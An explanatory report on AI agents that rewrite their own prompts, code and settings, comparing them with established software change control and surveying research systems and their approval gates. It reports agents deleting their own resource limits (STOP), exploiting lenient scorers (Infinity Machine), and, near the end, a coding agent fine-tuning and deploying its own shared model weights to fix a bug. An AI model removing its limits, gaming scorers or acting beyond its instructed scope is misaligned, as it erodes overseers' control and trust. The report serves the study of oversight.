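# Automated changes to code, configuration and prompts: are they ordinary maintenance, and where should oversight apply?

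## How was software changed and approved before AI agents?

In automated self-modification, a system, or a program working on it, makes lasting changes to the system's code, configuration or prompts without a person approving each one. Some AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps) now rewrite their own instructions or tools, test the changes and keep those that score well. Software that alters other software is much older. In the early 2000s, IBM was already planning systems that would install their own upgrades and remove them if something broke.

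Over the same decades, engineers developed change control, the rules for who may change a system, what they must check first, what they record and how they undo a change. Much of the debate about self-modifying agents concerns how well those rules fit them and where in the process a person should still approve or reject changes.

### The four layers

A system built around a language model has four layers that somebody can change. Code consists of instructions that programmers write in a programming language and the computer executes. Configuration consists of values that the code reads when it runs, such as a time limit, a server address or the name of the model to use. A prompt is text in ordinary language that the system gives the model, including standing instructions about its job. Model weights are the numbers inside the model, often billions, that training adjusts and that determine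 its output for a given input.

A British clinic might use an AI assistant to book appointments from patients' emails. The model picks the date out of each email, and a function in the code turns it into a calendar entry. A patient asks for 03/04, meaning 3 April, and the assistant books 4 March. A programmer can fix this in the code by rewriting the function to read the day first. If the function already supports both orders, somebody can change only the regional setting in the configuration, from US to UK. The clinic could also add a line to the prompt telling the model that patients write the day first and that it should pass the month on as a word. Or the model's developer could train the model further on a few thousand British emails paired with the correct bookings, changing its weights until it does this without being told.

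Each of the first three fixes edits a few lines of text, so a colleague can compare the old and new versions. Retraining changes a huge number of values at once, and nobody can read the difference line by line. Many organisations also rent their model from its developer and cannot change its weights, so they do their day-to-day maintenance in the other three layers.

### The kinds of maintenance

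Most work on software happens after its first release, and an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 14764, covers it. The definitions here follow the final draft of the third edition, ISO's *Software engineering* (2021). That edition, ISO's *Software engineering* (2022), was published in January 2022.

Corrective maintenance fixes a problem someone has found, like the clinic's wrong dates. Adaptive maintenance keeps the product usable when its surroundings change, such as when the clinic moves to a new email provider and the assistant has to connect to it. Preventive maintenance removes a fault before it shows up in the live system, such as when a programmer notices in November that the calendar code will fail on 29 February and fixes it. Perfective maintenance improves the existing product, for instance by making the assistant faster or its code easier to modify.

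ISO adds a fifth kind, additive maintenance, for new functions such as text-message reminders. It notes that larger additions can amount to a new development project. Emergency maintenance is an unscheduled patch that keeps a system running until somebody can make the proper correction.

All these categories are based on the purpose of the change. The definitions don't specify who makes it, although a note in the same draft mentions specialist support staff, business and operations staff, and end users. The standard can also cover test software and test databases.

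### Change control, step by step

Suppose the clinic picks the configuration fix. Editing one value takes seconds. Under change control, the edit is a small part of the work.

A software change starts with a request. For example, a receptionist reports that bookings are wrong, and a technician writes down the problem and what should change. ISO calls this document a modification request.

The next step is impact analysis, which means working out what else the change will affect. The technician finds that the assistant also sends a nightly list of appointments to a laboratory, and that the list follows the same regional setting. The laboratory's software expects American dates, so the one-word fix would have corrected the bookings but disrupted the blood tests. The request now has to include a change to the list.

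The technician then tests the change on a copy of the system, away from real patients. Some tests check that the fault is gone, and others, called regression tests, check that everything that worked before still works.

Approval is the next step. AXELOS's *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary* (2020), which covers terms from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, defines a change authority as the "person or group responsible for authorizing a change". This may be a colleague for a small fix, while a large change often goes to a change advisory board, a committee that meets to go through pending requests. Change-by-change approval means that a person accepts or rejects every change before it takes effect. ISO lists approval at two points in its process, after analysis of the request and after review of the modified system.

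After approval, the technician releases the change into live use and records what changed, when, why and on whose authority. If the change goes wrong, the technician can restore the previous version, which is called rollback. Rollback doesn't undo effects the change has already had, such as a patient turning up on the wrong day.

The formal version of all this for US government systems is control CM-3, "Configuration Change Control", in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces the text in FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*. CM-3 has seven parts. An organisation must:

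- decide which types of change fall under control;
- review each proposed change of those types and approve or reject it, with explicit attention to security and privacy;
- document the decision;
- carry out the approved changes;
- keep records of them for a set period;
- monitor and review the whole activity;
- coordinate it through a designated body that convenes at set times or on set occasions.

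The CM-3 control covers upgrades, changes to settings and operational procedures, and unscheduled and unauthorised changes, according to NIST's commentary in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*. But the control leaves many details to the organisation, including which types of change it covers and how long records are kept.

Neighbouring controls cover the remaining steps. CM-4 requires organisations to analyse a change's impact before making it, and an enhancement to CM-3 requires them to test the change before it is final. An enhancement to CM-2 requires them to keep earlier versions "to support rollback". CM-5 requires physical and technical restrictions on who can make changes. For a program that makes changes, the corresponding idea is its edit scope, which is the files, settings and permissions it is technically able to change.

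FedRAMP sorts cloud services into classes with different lists of required controls. CM-3 applies in Classes C and D. Only Class D, which has the longest list, requires an automatic mechanism that blocks a change until the approvals arrive. The catalogue also has an enhancement that requires two people to authorise a change and another that uses a program to roll changes out across all installed machines, but FedRAMP requires neither in any class.

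### Changes approved in advance

Sending every change through those steps is slow, and excessive for simple requests, so ITIL has a category called the standard change. The *ITILV3 Glossary* (2011) defines it as a pre-authorised change that is low in risk, is relatively common and follows a set procedure, such as a password reset or the provision of standard equipment to a new employee. Staff don't have to file a request for change, but they still log the work another way. AXELOS later dropped "relatively common" from the definition and added that the change should be "well understood and fully documented".

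Standard changes have standing approval, meaning that somebody approves a class of changes, or the process that makes them, once and in advance, within stated limits. Some regulated industries have similar legal schemes. *Change Management*, a policy of the American university Metro State, lists the conditions: a defined trigger starts the request, the tasks are well known, documented and proven, authority is given in advance, and the risk is usually low. According to *Change types* (2026) from ServiceNow, which sells software for managing such requests, a standard change also has "a proven history of success" and skips both peer approval and the advisory board.

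So a person approves a standard change in advance, by accepting a procedure and the judgement that its next use will resemble the previous ones.

Approval of changes outside the standard class has also moved away from the committee. Karu (2023), in *ITIL 4 Practitioner Change Enablement*, complains that companies "sadly and wrongly" turned the advisory board into an approval board, and that people came to see change management as something that slows work down. Karu argues that where a single team can do the work with little effect on anyone else, it can skip, lighten or fully automate many of the formal steps. Metro State's later policy, *Change Enablement*, applies the same advice to what ITIL calls normal changes, which need a fresh assessment each time. It keeps the board as a source of expert advice on high-impact changes and encourages authorisation closer to the work, through peer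 review or through automated testing, where a passed test can replace a signature.

That was the position in ITIL 4. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* reports that Version 5 initially left the practice guides unchanged, and that revisions planned for the second half of 2026 would add established uses of AI to some of them.

### What already ran without a person at the last step

AXELOS defines continuous deployment as a set of practices and tools for putting software changes into live use once they have passed "pre-defined automated tests". A programmer submits a change, and at most companies a colleague reviews it. A pipeline of programs then builds the software, runs the tests and, if they all pass, installs the new version without further human approval. A busy team may do this many times a day. The pipeline can replace any of the product's code or configuration, but people write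 the changes.

Tests miss some faults, so operators of large services also use staged rollouts. They release a change to a small share of machines or users first and expand the release only if nothing goes wrong. Monitoring software compares error rates between the old and new versions and can roll the change back automatically if the new version does worse.

Staged rollout limits the damage from common faults that show up quickly in error counts, but it does much less about faults that are rare, slow to appear, or of a kind nobody thought to measure. If a service has a million users and releases a change to 1% of them first, the first stage reaches 10,000 people. A fault that affects one user in a thousand will then affect about 10 people, instead of about 1,000 in a full release. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of affecting anyone in the first stage,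 so it will probably go unnoticed and be released to everyone.

Nearly all software relies on packages of other people's code, called dependencies, which keep changing. A dependency bot, such as GitHub's Dependabot or the open-source Renovate, checks the versions a project uses against the latest releases. When it finds a newer one, it edits the version number in the project's files and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit into the project. The project's tests run on the proposal, and by default a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Some teams give standing approval for small updates, letting the bot merge them if the tests pass.

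The bot often changes only a line or two, but the new version can bring in thousands of lines of code that nobody on the team has read.

In 2001, IBM declared that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to run. It proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that controls heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, Ganek and Corbi reported that operator error caused about 40% of computer outages. They also cited a survey of 1,867 respondents in which inadequate change control was among the most common causes of both system and application failures.

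*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) sets out the design in detail. Each component, such as a database or server, gets a program called an autonomic manager, which works in a loop towards goals that people supply. The manager monitors the component and its surroundings, analyses the data, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge throughout.

In their worked example, an accounting system installs five new software modules as an upgrade. Minutes later, regression tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately reverts to the old version. A diagnostic program then examines the log files and the dependencies between modules, identifies which of the three caused the fault, and sends a report to a software developer, who debugs the module for a later upgrade.

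In that story the machine chooses which versions to install, tunes its own settings and undoes its own mistakes, and a regression test determines whether the upgrade is accepted. Developers still write the new code. Kephart and Chess expected such systems to greatly reduce human error. They also warned that any mistakes people made in setting the goals would have much larger consequences and be hard to trace.

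IBM expected companies to hand over control gradually, and Ganek and Corbi laid out five levels. At the first two, staff do the analysis and take the actions themselves, with better tools at level 2. At level 3 the system recommends actions, and staff approve and start them. At level 4 the system acts on its own while staff check its results against agreed service targets. At level 5 business policies govern the operation, and people step in to monitor the business processes or alter the objectives. Staff therefore stop approving each change at level 4, and Ganek and Corbi expected companies to move to that level as they grew comfortable with the system's advice. *Fulfilling the vision of autonomic computing* (2010), published in *IEEE Computer* seven years after Kephart and Chess's article appeared there, credited the field with impressive achievements but judged the original vision unfulfilled.

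Automated program repair tools wrote the fix, which IBM had left to the developer. The best-known industrial example is SapFix, which Facebook began testing in 2018. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* describes how it worked on the company's Android app. The testing tool Sapienz found a crash and helped locate the fault, together with Infer, a program that checks code without running it. If the crash occurred very often, SapFix could undo all or part of the code change that had introduced it. For more complex crashes, it tried templates that a companion tool, described in Facebook's *Getafix*, had drawn from engineers' past repairs. If no template fitted, it made small alterations to the faulty statement until one worked.

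SapFix usually generated several candidate patches for a bug, then checked whether the code still compiled with each patch, whether the crash was gone and whether new crashes had appeared. For the two crash checks, it used tests that developers had already written and tests that Sapienz generated. It did all of this without human help and separately from the main codebase.

If a patch passed, SapFix sent it to an engineer. If the engineer accepted it, SapFix merged it into the codebase and removed the other candidates; otherwise, it dropped the patch. Facebook stressed that the tool "can't implement its own proposed fixes", even though at this stage it worked only on bugs that Sapienz had caught before release.

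## How do current systems change their own code, prompts and settings?

SapFix repaired Facebook's app, and an engineer accepted or rejected every patch. The systems below repair their own harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and settings that turn a language model into a working agent. In most of them, a program decides which repairs to keep.

The other way to improve an agent is to change the model's weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys both methods and describes changes to the harness as typically faster and easier to reverse.

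### The loop

Most of these systems run some version of the same loop:

1. Run the current version of the agent on a set of tasks and score the results.
2. Collect the failures, along with logs of what the agent did.
3. Pass them to a proposer, usually a language model, which suggests a change to a prompt, a setting or the code.
4. Run the changed version on the evaluation set, a fixed collection of tasks for scoring proposed changes.
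5. Apply the gate, which is the test or rule that decides whether to keep the change.
6. Go back to step 1 with whatever the gate has kept, until the time or money runs out.

The clinic from the previous section could set this up with 50 old emails whose correct bookings its staff have checked. Suppose the assistant gets 41 right. The logs show that five of the nine failures involve dates written with the day first, so the proposer adds a line about British dates to the prompt. The new version gets 45 right, and the gate keeps it. The loop could run dozens of times over a weekend and leave the clinic with a prompt that nobody there had read.

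Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, group the steps into four stages: diagnose, propose, validate and deploy. They warn against learning from one failure at a time. A run may fail because of a random slip, such as a mistyped command, or a real fault in the harness. A proposer that reacts to each failure separately adds rules for problems that don't exist, so several recent systems first look for failures that recur across many runs.

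In the last stage, some systems install the winning version as the new default, while others store it in an archive for later rounds to build on. Shah and Kathrotia compare designs by who proposes the edits, what code the edits can touch and where the evaluator is located. They recommend keeping the grading scripts and logs in read-only storage that the proposer can't reach.

### Editing only the prompts

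GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is a prompt optimiser for systems that make several model calls, each with its own prompt. It splits its examples into one set for learning from failures and another for choosing between candidates. In each round, GEPA runs an existing version of the system on a few examples from the first set. It records the model's reasoning, the output of any tools and any text from the scorer, such as a compiler's error messages. A language model reads this record and rewrites one of the prompts. GEPA then reruns the same examples and keeps the new version only if its average score has gone up. It scores each version it keeps on the whole second set and, when the budget runs out, returns the version with the best average on that set.

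GEPA keeps any version that does best on at least one example, unless another version matches or beats it on every example. It then picks a version to build on at random, favouring those that lead on many examples. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the top scorer.

The prompts become much longer in the process. One prompt, for a system that answers questions by searching twice, began as a single line asking for a second search query. The final version was about a page long and explained the purpose of the second search. It included an instruction to search for the wider region when the question is about that region and the first search has found the population of a small parish in it.

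Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini and from 45.2 to 54.9 with Qwen3 8B. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 38 to 69 on the question-answering task, while Qwen3 8B gained less than two points on a test of following instructions. An optional step that merges two lines of prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score on that test to 28.2, below the original prompt's 36.9. GEPA can't change the model, the scoring or its own procedure, and no person approves the prompts as it runs.

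### Editing the code that does the improving

Two years earlier, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had built a program that edits its own code. It starts as a short "improver". Given some other program and a function that scores it, the improver asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the improver its own code to improve. The score of an improver is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. If I(t) is the improver after t rounds, L the language model and u that average score, then

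I(t) = I(t−1) applied to (u, I(t−1), L).

Each improver takes its own code as input and returns its successor. The model, scoring function, tasks and number of rounds stay fixed, but no outside program compares the successor with its predecessor. The code that selects between candidates is part of what the loop rewrites, so a later version can select differently.

The main test was a puzzle in which a program must work out a hidden rule about strings of bits from examples, some of them mislabelled. With GPT-4, the average score on fresh puzzles rose over the first three rounds. It fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so the model proposing changes has to be good enough to begin with. Zelikman and colleagues also tried one of the better improvers from the puzzle runs on five other tasks. It beat the original improver on all five, by margins ranging from 1.5 points on an assignment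 problem similar to scheduling to 54 points on a classic logic problem.

An early version of STOP put its limits on running time and model calls in the improver's own prompt, and later rounds of self-improvement deleted them. Zelikman and colleagues therefore moved the limits into the scoring function, which the loop could not rewrite.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the loop to a whole coding agent. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for practical systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark tests instead.

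The first agent had tools for running commands and editing files. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model whose weights stayed fixed. To make each new agent, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier ones. A model reads the parent's code and its log from a benchmark task, then writes a request for one new feature. This model also sees the benchmark's private tests for the task, which the agent doesn't see while solving it. It is prompted to suggest only general improvements. The parent then builds the feature into a copy of its own code.

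On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, the loop tests each new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it works at all. If the agent solves over 40% and ranks in the top two, it gets another 140. Any agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, but a low score makes it less likely to become a parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

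After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent solved 50% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were the kind a human engineer might make, such as adding an editing tool that replaces a few lines instead of the whole file, or having the agent make several attempts and pick the best. They also helped when the agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of 200 tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

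In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, keeping a change meant only adding it to an archive. They ran everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits, and never used the new agents on real projects, so a bad change that reached the archive only wasted some computing time.

### Editing the proposer

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves the agent that writes the changes, but not the step that decides what to work on, which its designers wrote by hand for coding tasks. In a follow-up, *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too. A hyperagent is one program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can modify any part of the program, including the meta agent itself. The initial meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase at a given location.

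The loop can therefore change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of model calls, in either part. In the main experiments, it cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say they fixed these for safety, to keep runs comparable and to prevent gamed evaluations.

The parent rule gives each agent in the archive a weight:

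weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores so far and n is the number of working children the agent already has. Suppose m is 0.45. An agent that scores 0.50 and has five children gets a weight of about 0.10, while an agent that scores 0.30 and has no children gets 0.18. The lower-scoring agent is therefore nearly twice as likely to be the next parent. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the loop rewrite this rule too.

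On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly matching the older system. Their advantage appeared outside coding. When they predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, their accuracy on held-out papers rose from 0% to 71%. The starting score overstates the improvement, because the first agent scored 0% only by giving its answers in the wrong format. With the meta agent frozen in its original form, the median result stayed at 0%. An existing hand-built reviewer scored 63%. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that Zhang and colleagues had adapted by hand scored 59%, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' result.

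A transfer test gives better evidence that the proposer itself had improved. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, froze them, and had them build a grader for olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds, the best graders scored 0.62, against 0 for those from the original meta agent. The evolved meta agents had added a log of past scores and a memory of what had worked. When the loop started from a grader built by experts, accuracy on the full benchmark rose only from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues say the results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

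### A scorer the agent can't touch

The Infinity Machine is a research agent that one independent researcher built and ran in October 2026. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, divides it into a "genome", which the system may edit, and a "kernel", which it may not. The genome holds the prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons and the procedure of the meta agent that proposes edits. The kernel holds the scorers, the hidden test data, the budget, the version history and the gate. Ganesan's rule is that anything the agent could use to change its own grade belongs in the kernel.

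A proposed edit to the genome goes through these checks:

- It may change at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and every kernel file must stay identical to the byte.
- The score may not fall by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, one of which the proposer doesn't work from.
- Running the new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much as running the old one.
- If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review instead of activating it.

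The last check is unusual, since most loops would accept their best result so far. It exists because a huge jump may mean the scorer is broken, and Ganesan's agents had exploited lenient scorers four times on the research tasks. In the terms of the previous section, edits within the limits have standing approval, but a person must approve any edit with a suspiciously large gain.

The gate has evaluated only one self-written change so far. After 16 runs, the system added four lessons to its playbook, such as not repeating searches covered in earlier notes. The new version scored 0.944 on the first set of tasks, up from 0.927, and both versions scored a perfect 1.000 on the second. But the new version cost 2.02 times as much to run, so the gate rejected it.

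That trial couldn't have tested the rule about large gains, because scores are capped at 1 and the old version had already scored 0.927. Ganesan reports improvements on published results for four open problems in quantum information, but the unmodified genome produced all of them. Ganesan made the most important changes to the harness by hand, such as replacing the list of search strategies for mathematics. The Infinity Machine gives a detailed design for a gate, but there is almost no evidence yet about how well the gate works.

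### Review by other models

Ouroboros is an open-source agent that rewrites its own core code, and the check its changes must pass is more like a code review than an exam. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a change begins. The agent can be given improvement as a separate task, and finishing one round can schedule the next. The agent can also open a repair when a fault comes up during ordinary work.

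Both kinds of change go through the same process before entering the codebase. Automatic checks run first, and the system takes a digital fingerprint of the proposed edit. A panel of language models then reviews the edit against a written constitution, a list of principles whose core the agent can't delete. The edit can't pass if too few reviewers respond. Before saving, the system compares the fingerprint again to make sure the edit hasn't changed since the review. No person takes part unless the owner steps in.

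The owner sets the limits in advance by choosing one of three modes. The strictest blocks all edits to the agent's own repository. The middle one allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and the loosest allows edits to protected files too, subject to review. A supervisor program outside the repository can stop everything at the operator's command, and the agent can't raise its own spending limit with its ordinary tools. The choice of model also matters because a different model can change the agent's abilities, its costs and what it refuses to do. In the main deployment, model changes go through a separate channel for the operator.

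That deployment, called Hope, has talked to about 3,600 people by chat, voice, email and social media. Between February and 6 August 2026, it made 1,085 commits (saved changes) to its own code, or nearly seven a day. When people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. Its self-reviews also kept failing because they included more text than the model could take in, so it rewrote the code that selects files for review. That repair changed part of the review process itself, which is in the same repository as everything else.

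The panel had recently been blocking 63.5% of attempted edits, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the blocked edits were bad or how many of the accepted ones were good. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that model reviewers can share blind spots with the agent they check. Ouroboros has set records on several benchmarks, including 87% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks. But those runs used frozen copies with self-editing turned off and compared them with other companies' harnesses, so they don't measure how much the self-editing helped.

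### A weekly loop at Salesforce

Salesforce runs a more cautious loop on a tool its engineers use to write "skills", which are folders of instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular job. Human reviewers kept making the same comments on new skills. In *Closing the Loop*, Sechdeva explains how the company feeds those comments back into the tool's own instructions.

The loop is scheduled weekly but runs only if at least 15 pull requests for new skills have been merged and none of its earlier proposals is still open. The minimum is meant to stop the loop from learning one reviewer's personal taste. A program collects the reviewers' comments and discards replies from authors and bots. A language model then groups the rest and ranks them by frequency and severity. An editing agent makes up to five improvements, changing at most 100 lines.

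The edited tool then has to pass three kinds of test. The first checks whether its skills activate on the right requests, using 20 queries with more than 80 other skills loaded. The second applies 21 mechanical rules about names and formats, and the third has language models grade the quality of the writing. If any result gets worse, the loop stops. Otherwise, it opens a draft pull request, and a human reviewer decides whether to merge it. Because a person must approve each change, the loop is not automated self-modification by this report's definition.

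Only two of the first six cycles changed anything, and three stopped at the start for lack of new comments. After Salesforce changed its formatting conventions, reviewers flagged the same outdated guidance in five pull requests, and the seventh cycle made five corrections. Sechdeva measures success by whether repeated comments disappear. That is sensible, but there is no comparison group. Contributors' merge times fell from three days to two when the tool was introduced, before the loop existed, so the loop did not cause that drop.

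Salesforce already merges some other changes without human review, including bot settings and evaluation datasets, which it classes as low-risk. These changes must pass the automatic tests and a review bot, and any comments must be resolved. Classing evaluation datasets as low-risk is debatable, since Hyperagents and the Infinity Machine both keep theirs out of the agent's reach. Sechdeva wants the skills themselves to merge this way eventually, so a second loop edits the review bot's guidance based on which of its comments people accept or dispute.

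The table below starts with the design that opens the least of its own loop to editing.

| Design | Part of the loop it can edit | What stays fixed | Who or what accepts a change | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | None, only the prompts of the system it tunes | Model, scoring, optimiser | Score on a few examples, then on a selection set | 12.2 and 9.6 points on average, with two models |
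| Salesforce's loop | None in the main loop; a second loop edits the review bot's guidance | Tests, size limits, minimum of 15 merged pull requests | Three kinds of test, then a person | Fewer repeated comments, no controlled measurement |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent that writes the changes | Model, benchmark, step that picks what to work on, parent rule | Any agent that runs and can edit code enters the archive | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench |
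| Infinity Machine | The proposer's prompt and procedure | Scorers, hidden data, gate, budget | Automatic gate; a person for gains above 0.3 | None from self-editing; the gate rejected the only candidate |
| Hyperagents | The whole proposer | Model, evaluator, task data, parent rule | Any agent that runs enters the archive | 0 to 71% on paper review, partly from fixing the answer format |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The whole proposer and its choice between candidates | Model, scoring function, tasks, number of rounds | The current improver, by score | Higher scores with GPT-4, lower with two weaker models |
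| Ouroboros | The proposer, the choice of what to work on and the review code | Supervisor, core of the constitution, spending limit, operator's stop command | Panel of language models, within the owner's chosen mode | Not measured separately |

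## Does this differ in kind from ordinary software maintenance?

Self-modifying loops edit text files, run tests and keep or discard the result, as programmers have done for decades. Whether this differs in kind from ordinary maintenance depends partly on what "kind" means, and the most useful definition concerns controls such as regression tests, change requests and rollback. The difference is one of kind if a control no longer serves the purpose it serves when people make the changes, however carefully they apply it. Otherwise, the difference is one of speed and scale.

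### The case for continuity

Loom, described in *First Light* (lispmeister, 2026), is a small agent that changes its own code, and nearly all the techniques it uses predate language models. A component called the Lab reads a task from a file, edits the code with the help of a language model and commits the result. Once the Lab finishes, another component, Prime, compares the new version with the old one in the version-control tool Git and runs the project's tests. The new version is then either promoted or rolled back. A supervisor copies the repositories, creates isolated containers and enforces time limits, but makes no decisions about the work. The pipeline succeeded in five runs out of five, taking 36 seconds on average. Loom's first real self-modification added line numbers to the tool it uses to read files.

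A programmer from 2015 would recognise everything there except the model, and might well have asked for the line numbers too.

Other agents also make familiar changes to themselves. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) works on its own full Python codebase. Pan (2026) reports in *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* that one of its early changes replaced a tool that overwrote whole files with one that edits only the relevant lines. Pan remarks that any senior engineer would have done the same after reviewing the first version. By the ninth round, the agent had added a tool for navigating large codebases. ISO classifies maintenance by purpose, so these changes are all perfective maintenance, whether a person or an agent makes them.

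Making changes without a person approving each one isn't new either. Standard changes, continuous deployment and level 4 of IBM's scheme all moved approval from individual changes to the process that produces them. Teams that let a dependency bot merge small updates already run code that no one on the team has read. Human maintainers were never a fully reliable benchmark, as IBM's figures on operator error showed.

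Most current loops also don't change the model's weights, the one component that nobody can read line by line, so restoring the old files restores the old agent. There are exceptions, such as the model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), which edits its own weights and keeps the edits that test well. But an organisation that runs a loop only on its prompts and code can store, compare and undo every change with tools it already has.

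This is a good argument, and it is enough for many systems, but the same tool can serve a different purpose in a different process. For example, a regression test is the same code whether a person or an automated loop wrote the change, but how much a pass proves depends on which of them wrote it.

### Changes selected for passing the test

A programmer usually writes a change for a reason, then runs the tests to check whether the reason was sound. An automated loop generates many candidate changes and keeps those that pass the tests. If a useless change has a one in twenty chance of passing by luck, a programmer who tries one will probably see it fail, but a loop that tries 100 will keep about five. The test results don't distinguish those five from real improvements.

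Older maintenance also involved some of this. SapFix altered faulty statements until the crash tests passed, and most programmers have at some point kept changing a line until the tests passed. But SapFix sent the patches that passed to an engineer, who could judge independently of the tests whether each patch made sense.

The effect grows with the number of candidates and with how often the loop reuses the same tests. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a run of autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model and keeps an edit only if the model's error on validation data falls. The agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that transferred. Those changes cut the time needed to match the quality of GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A human team would not normally test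 700 variants of one program against a single metric.

A test used to select changes can't also certify them, so someone has to hold back tasks that played no part in the selection. In HarnessOpt-Bench, a benchmark that Schmid also covers, an agent edits its harness using feedback from one set of tasks, and a separate system scores the result on hidden tasks. Ordinary regression testing doesn't need held-out tasks as long as people write their changes for reasons other than passing the tests. Regression testing is therefore a weaker control when tests select the changes, although the familiar remedy of holding out tasks restores most of its strength.

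### The changed system makes the next change

Compilers had this property long before agents did. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run, and many compilers translate their own next version. In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, Monperrus recalls Ken Thompson's warning from a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", that somebody who plants malicious code in a compiler's executable file can make it copy itself into every later version. Programmers who read the compiler's source code would find nothing wrong.

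Monperrus argues that the same question of trust now applies to coding agents. Monperrus suggests that if an agent can regenerate itself from a written specification, people can treat its code as disposable and review the agent by auditing the specification. That would save a lot of review work, but two agents can satisfy the same specification and differ in everything it leaves open, including what they do with a customer's files. Monperrus also asks whether people should trust the specification, the model weights, the first-generation agent or the environment it runs in, and auditing the specification covers only the first of these.

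Agents differ to varying degrees from a compiler, which doesn't decide what its successor should do. The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves that decision to a fixed step, while *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* makes no distinction between the agent that edits and the agent it edits.

There is some evidence that coding agents do worse when they build on their own changes. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) reconstructs 100 maintenance episodes from 50 real Python projects, each with three consecutive tasks. The experimenters ran each task after the first twice, with the same agent and hidden tests, starting once from the project developers' code and once from code the agent had changed in the earlier tasks. Across 1,996 pairs of runs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average when they started from code they had changed. The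 drop appeared in all ten combinations of coding system and model.

The cause was less alarming than the headline figure suggests. The agents' code was not much harder to maintain, but it already failed some tests from the earlier tasks, and those failures carried over. A team that reruns all the old tests after every change would catch some of these failures, but only where its own tests cover the same behavior as the hidden ones. The 5.6 points also don't measure how much a self-modifying agent could impair its own later work. The agents were maintaining other people's projects, so they were equally capable in both runs, whereas an agent that damages its own editing tool has to repair it with the damaged tool.

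Small losses can also add up. If a gate with the Infinity Machine's tolerance of 0.03 compared each version only with the previous one, ten accepted changes could lower the score by 0.3 without breaking the rule. People who run such a loop should therefore also compare new versions with a much older one. They also need a working copy of the agent, or some simpler program, that the loop can't change, so that rollback doesn't depend on the version that went wrong. Both precautions are extra work for a team used to comparing each version with the last, but neither requires a new kind of control.

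### The agent chooses the method

The clinic's wrong dates could have been repaired in any of the system's four layers, and an instruction to make the bookings correct doesn't specify which. A human technician decides using knowledge of what the job normally includes and a change request that names the thing to be changed before work starts. With older automation, anyone who knew the task also knew roughly what the program would change, because a dependency bot edits version numbers and SapFix edited the statement that crashed.

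*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which the AI security company Irregular published in September 2026, is the clearest demonstration that agents are different. The experiment used an open-weights model, which an organisation can download and run on its own machines. One copy of the model powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same file of weights.

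The application translated plain English requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, a request for a new column containing the rating minus 1.09 should produce one line of kelp that adds the column. At the start, the application scored 0% on a set of held-out queries. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries properly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, local evaluation tools, training utilities, the model's weights and the deployment path for new models.

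The coding agent attributed the problem to the model it shared with the application. It fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples for a particular job, and then installed the result. The new model served both the application and every future instance of the coding agent, so a request to fix a bug in one program also changed the agent that does the maintenance.

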